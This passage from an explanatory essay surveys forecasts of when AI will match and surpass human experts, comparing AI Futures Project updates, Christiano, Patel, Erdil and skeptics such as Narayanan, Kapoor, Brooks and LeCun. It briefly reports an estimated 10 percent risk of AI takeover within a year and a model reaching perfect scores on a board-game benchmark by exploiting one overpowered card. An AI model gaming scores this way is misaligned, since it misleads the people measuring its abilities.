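Their dates have since moved a great deal. Eli Lifland, another member of the team, put his median for AI better than top experts at 2031 in April 2025 and at 2035 by January 2026. The dates then began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates but changed the method. The team had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody could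 say what length of task corresponds to a fully automated programmer, so they now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will exist before 2028. Their forecast therefore puts the two milestones close together, perhaps in the same year.

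They dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on the capability index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
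| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because these methods rely heavily on the same few observations of AI companies, especially Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates are too early.

Another problem with the February date is that it comes from a small set of unusually fast model runs. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and the date uses only the runs that match it. Even their fastest forecast from August had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The runs that match it continue to be fast afterward. Keeping only those runs is right if the model is sound and the world took an unlikely path, but a surprise of that size is also a reason to suspect the model or the measurement.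 They looked for a mistake in the model and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the dates became later.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He thinks the new dates move in the right direction, but worries that some people now expect full superintelligence in 2027 instead of considering it possible. He also complains that most of the evidence was available months earlier, so people were partly making up for having reacted slowly.

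### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano's forecast attracted particular attention because of his position. He helped invent the technique of training language models on people's judgments of their answers, later led the US government's AI Safety Institute, and has recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026 that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He defines superintelligence as AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at around 10 percent, and higher if companies take no precautions that would slow them down.

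Christiano didn't give a separate date for human-level AI. He expects little gap between human-level and superhuman AI because automation would rapidly increase both the quality and the quantity of AI research labor, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. The growth models mostly cover only the quantity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was influenced by METR's finding and by hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

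His forecast still gives a two-in-three chance that superintelligence will not arrive within the year. If it doesn't, he will not have been wrong, and only a long series of such forecasts could show whether his probabilities are good.

Patel had changed his mind a few days earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that at the start of the year he thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field soon after that, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

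Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics, where an OpenAI system solved the Navier-Stokes problem in 88 hours. Ord had pointed out that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a famous problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand, so proved conjectures are only part of what they value. An AI company mainly wants a recipe that produces a better model, and doesn't much mind if nobody knows why it works.

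He also thinks that someone persistent enough could make many discoveries in AI by combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that they could have invented it two years earlier, since several had already seen the value of its central mechanism. The example lends the view some support, but hindsight makes the discovery look easier than it was. Researchers in 2015 had many promising ideas to combine and had to find out which combination was worth building at scale.

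Two weeks later, Patel (2026) answered readers' doubts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. One reader, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely agreed about the present. He said that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a system that can solve a Millennium Prize problem can't edit his videos. But he argued that AI research is one of the narrow areas where machines are strong, and that its results improve AI in general. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Those models came out about six years apart, so progress would have to become roughly six times faster, compared with the doubling that METR estimated.

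Cindy Wu raised a harder objection. She wrote that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that can't be gamed, and that improving the score afterward is the easy part. Patel replied that several good measures already exist or would be simple to define: how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that methods invented for one measurable task tend to help with others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation and first tested reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming.

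Wu had also said that better measures need better data. Patel cited a study he had paid for, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network design did. But the data had improved mostly because researchers filtered it better and generated artificial text, which required no expertise outside machine learning. AI systems could presumably learn to do that too.

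This answers part of the objection. Prediction error is easy to measure, but it's a poor guide to which abilities a model will gain. Game scores can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra got its perfect scores on Epoch AI's board game by finding one overpowered card. If automated researchers raise scores in ways that don't carry over to other work, Patel's first milestone could arrive on time and his second much later.

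### Skeptics' dates

Skeptics give fewer dates, partly because many of them doubt that the milestones are well defined. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made the most systematic case for this doubt in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe the history of computing as a ladder of generality, from machines built for one task, through programmable computers and machine learning, to pretrained language models that follow instructions. With each higher rung, getting a computer to do a new task takes less effort.

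People who have reached one step toward general AI can't see how many steps remain. Once programmable computers existed, the organizers of a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College hoped that ten people could make significant progress toward machine intelligence in one summer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who now say AGI needs only one more step may be making the same mistake, since one apparent step can turn out to be several. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies and institutions adopt even very capable technology slowly. They also doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at tasks such as forecasting elections, where the unpredictability of the world, not the forecaster's intelligence, limits accuracy.

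The ladder has an advantage over Denning and Lewis's hierarchy because it doesn't rule out a lower rung doing the work of a higher one. It supports the view that progress has needed new methods, but it is little help in predicting how long the next rung will take. An enthusiast could point out that recent rungs have come quickly. Deep learning took off in 2012, pretrained language models in 2018, models that follow instructions in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. That pattern is also weak evidence, because the gaps depend on which advances are counted as rungs.

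The roboticist Rodney Brooks has been more pessimistic. In a 2014 post that MIRI quotes, he wrote that with spectacular luck people might have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. He argued that computing power alone doesn't produce understanding. His example was aircraft, which existed for more than a century before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird. Faster computers helped only after somebody worked out the mathematics of stalling. In 2018 he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

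Good, like Brooks, thought that the lizard was the hard part, but he expected a baby Newton to require only a little more. Brooks did not estimate the time between human-level AI and superintelligence, and his statements suggest that he considered the question too remote to be useful. The computer scientist Kaj Sotala noticed that Brooks argued in the 2014 post that predictions about AI are mostly guesses, but then confidently made one himself.

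Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn from text and not from the physical world. He thinks getting there will take a different kind of system, and he favors systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more, and that it would arrive gradually. On his view, progress beyond human level would also be gradual.

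These statements all predate the mathematical results of 2026, which make it harder to argue that systems trained mainly on text can't find anything new. The results don't affect LeCun's point about the physical world or Brooks's point about robots.

### How an assumption becomes a gap

| Forecaster | Statement | Human-level AI | Gap to superintelligence | Assumption about the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
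| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | About 16 years, to a very high endpoint | Exponential growth in computing continues through every grade |
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | 2040 (median) | 10% chance of 2 years or less, 75% of 30 or less | Various |
| Brooks | 2014 | Very remote | None given | Each step needs new understanding |
| LeCun | 2024 | At least a decade away | Gradual | Human-level AI needs a new kind of system |
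| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | During 2027, in the story | Months | Steps get harder, but research speeds up more |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | No date; economic change takes decades | They doubt the milestone | Unknown number of rungs, each with a new method |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI researcher probably in 2027 | Months to a few years | As in *AI 2027* |
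| Patel | November 2026 | AI researcher within about two years | Roughly a year or two | Gains in checkable research spread to everything |
| Christiano | November 2026 | No separate date | One-third chance of superintelligence within a year | Automation improves both the number and quality of researchers |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation in 2040 (median) | Short only if software alone can drive an explosion | Limited computing power and data probably slow the loop |

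The last row comes from a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The two men know the same evidence and accept much of the same reasoning. Erdil says they differ mainly over the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could improve itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips and almost no new data from the world. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

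Erdil describes such an explosion as, say, ten years of progress in six months. Suppose that superintelligence is ten years beyond the first automated AI researcher at today's pace. The explosion would shorten that gap to six months, while a pace that doubled and stayed there would shorten it to five years. The two forecasts differ only in what they assume about the pace of progress after the first automated researcher.

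A modest difference in probability can also produce a large difference in dates. In a hypothetical case, an explosion would bring AI better than every expert by the end of 2029, and without one the date is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2030 through 2054. A forecaster who gives the explosion a 55 percent chance would have a median date before 2030. At 45 percent the median would be 2032, and at 15 percent it would be 2040, the year Erdil names for full automation.

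Medians more than a decade apart can exaggerate how much people disagree. Kokotajlo and Erdil thought that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that either was high enough to require serious planning.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Enthusiasts have often predicted advances too early. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. AI at the end of 2025 was better than any person at some things and worse than most people at others, so he was wrong on any ordinary reading. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He still has a year, but the best current models fall short of that standard in ordinary office work.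 Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the main dangers people debated in 2023 and 2024 also did not appear when predicted. He thinks the competitive culture of the San Francisco AI companies amplifies every concern.

Kurzweil's forecast has held up better. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2025 GPT-4.5 passed a version based on five-minute conversations, although he had a much longer and stricter test in mind.

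Mainstream experts have made large errors in the other direction. In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. They also put that achievement after 2047, their combined date for machines that do every task better than people, which makes little sense because solving such problems is one of those tasks.

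Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would reach 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The forecast was far too slow, although the benchmark's questions change over time and a new set may be harder for later models.

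People who expect different futures often make the same short-term predictions, even though these examples might suggest that enthusiasts underestimate and skeptics overestimate the time that AI needs. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's results about equally well. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks and too low on AI companies' revenue.

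One year of benchmark scores therefore did little to distinguish between the camps. Lifland and Erdil could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about whether a machine with those scores can automate research. A better test would be to ask forecasters about quantities they disagree on, such as how much faster AI companies will be improving their models in a year.

*AI 2027* made predictions of that kind, which have been hard to score. In the spring of 2026, a discussion at Second Thoughts cited an estimate that AI was speeding up research by only 17 percent as much as the scenario had predicted for that date. The companies' revenue had reached 80 percent of the prediction, and later passed it. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. AI probably improved quickly in between, but the November figure also relied on METR's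 new estimate, so part of the change may come from a difference in measurement.

General opinion has swung in a similar way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that forecasts became shorter after the first reasoning models, longer during 2025, and much shorter again in early 2026, while AI kept getting more useful every month. Readers of any single forecast from this period should probably allow for its author's mood at the time.

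Nobody can yet check a forecast of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, because no machine is human-level in the strict sense. If the gap is short, there will also be few chances to check a forecast while it still matters. Ord points out that faster self-improvement would mean larger jumps in ability from one model to the next, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. A company that releases a model every three months would release about 40 during a ten-year passage to superintelligence, but only two during a six-month passage.
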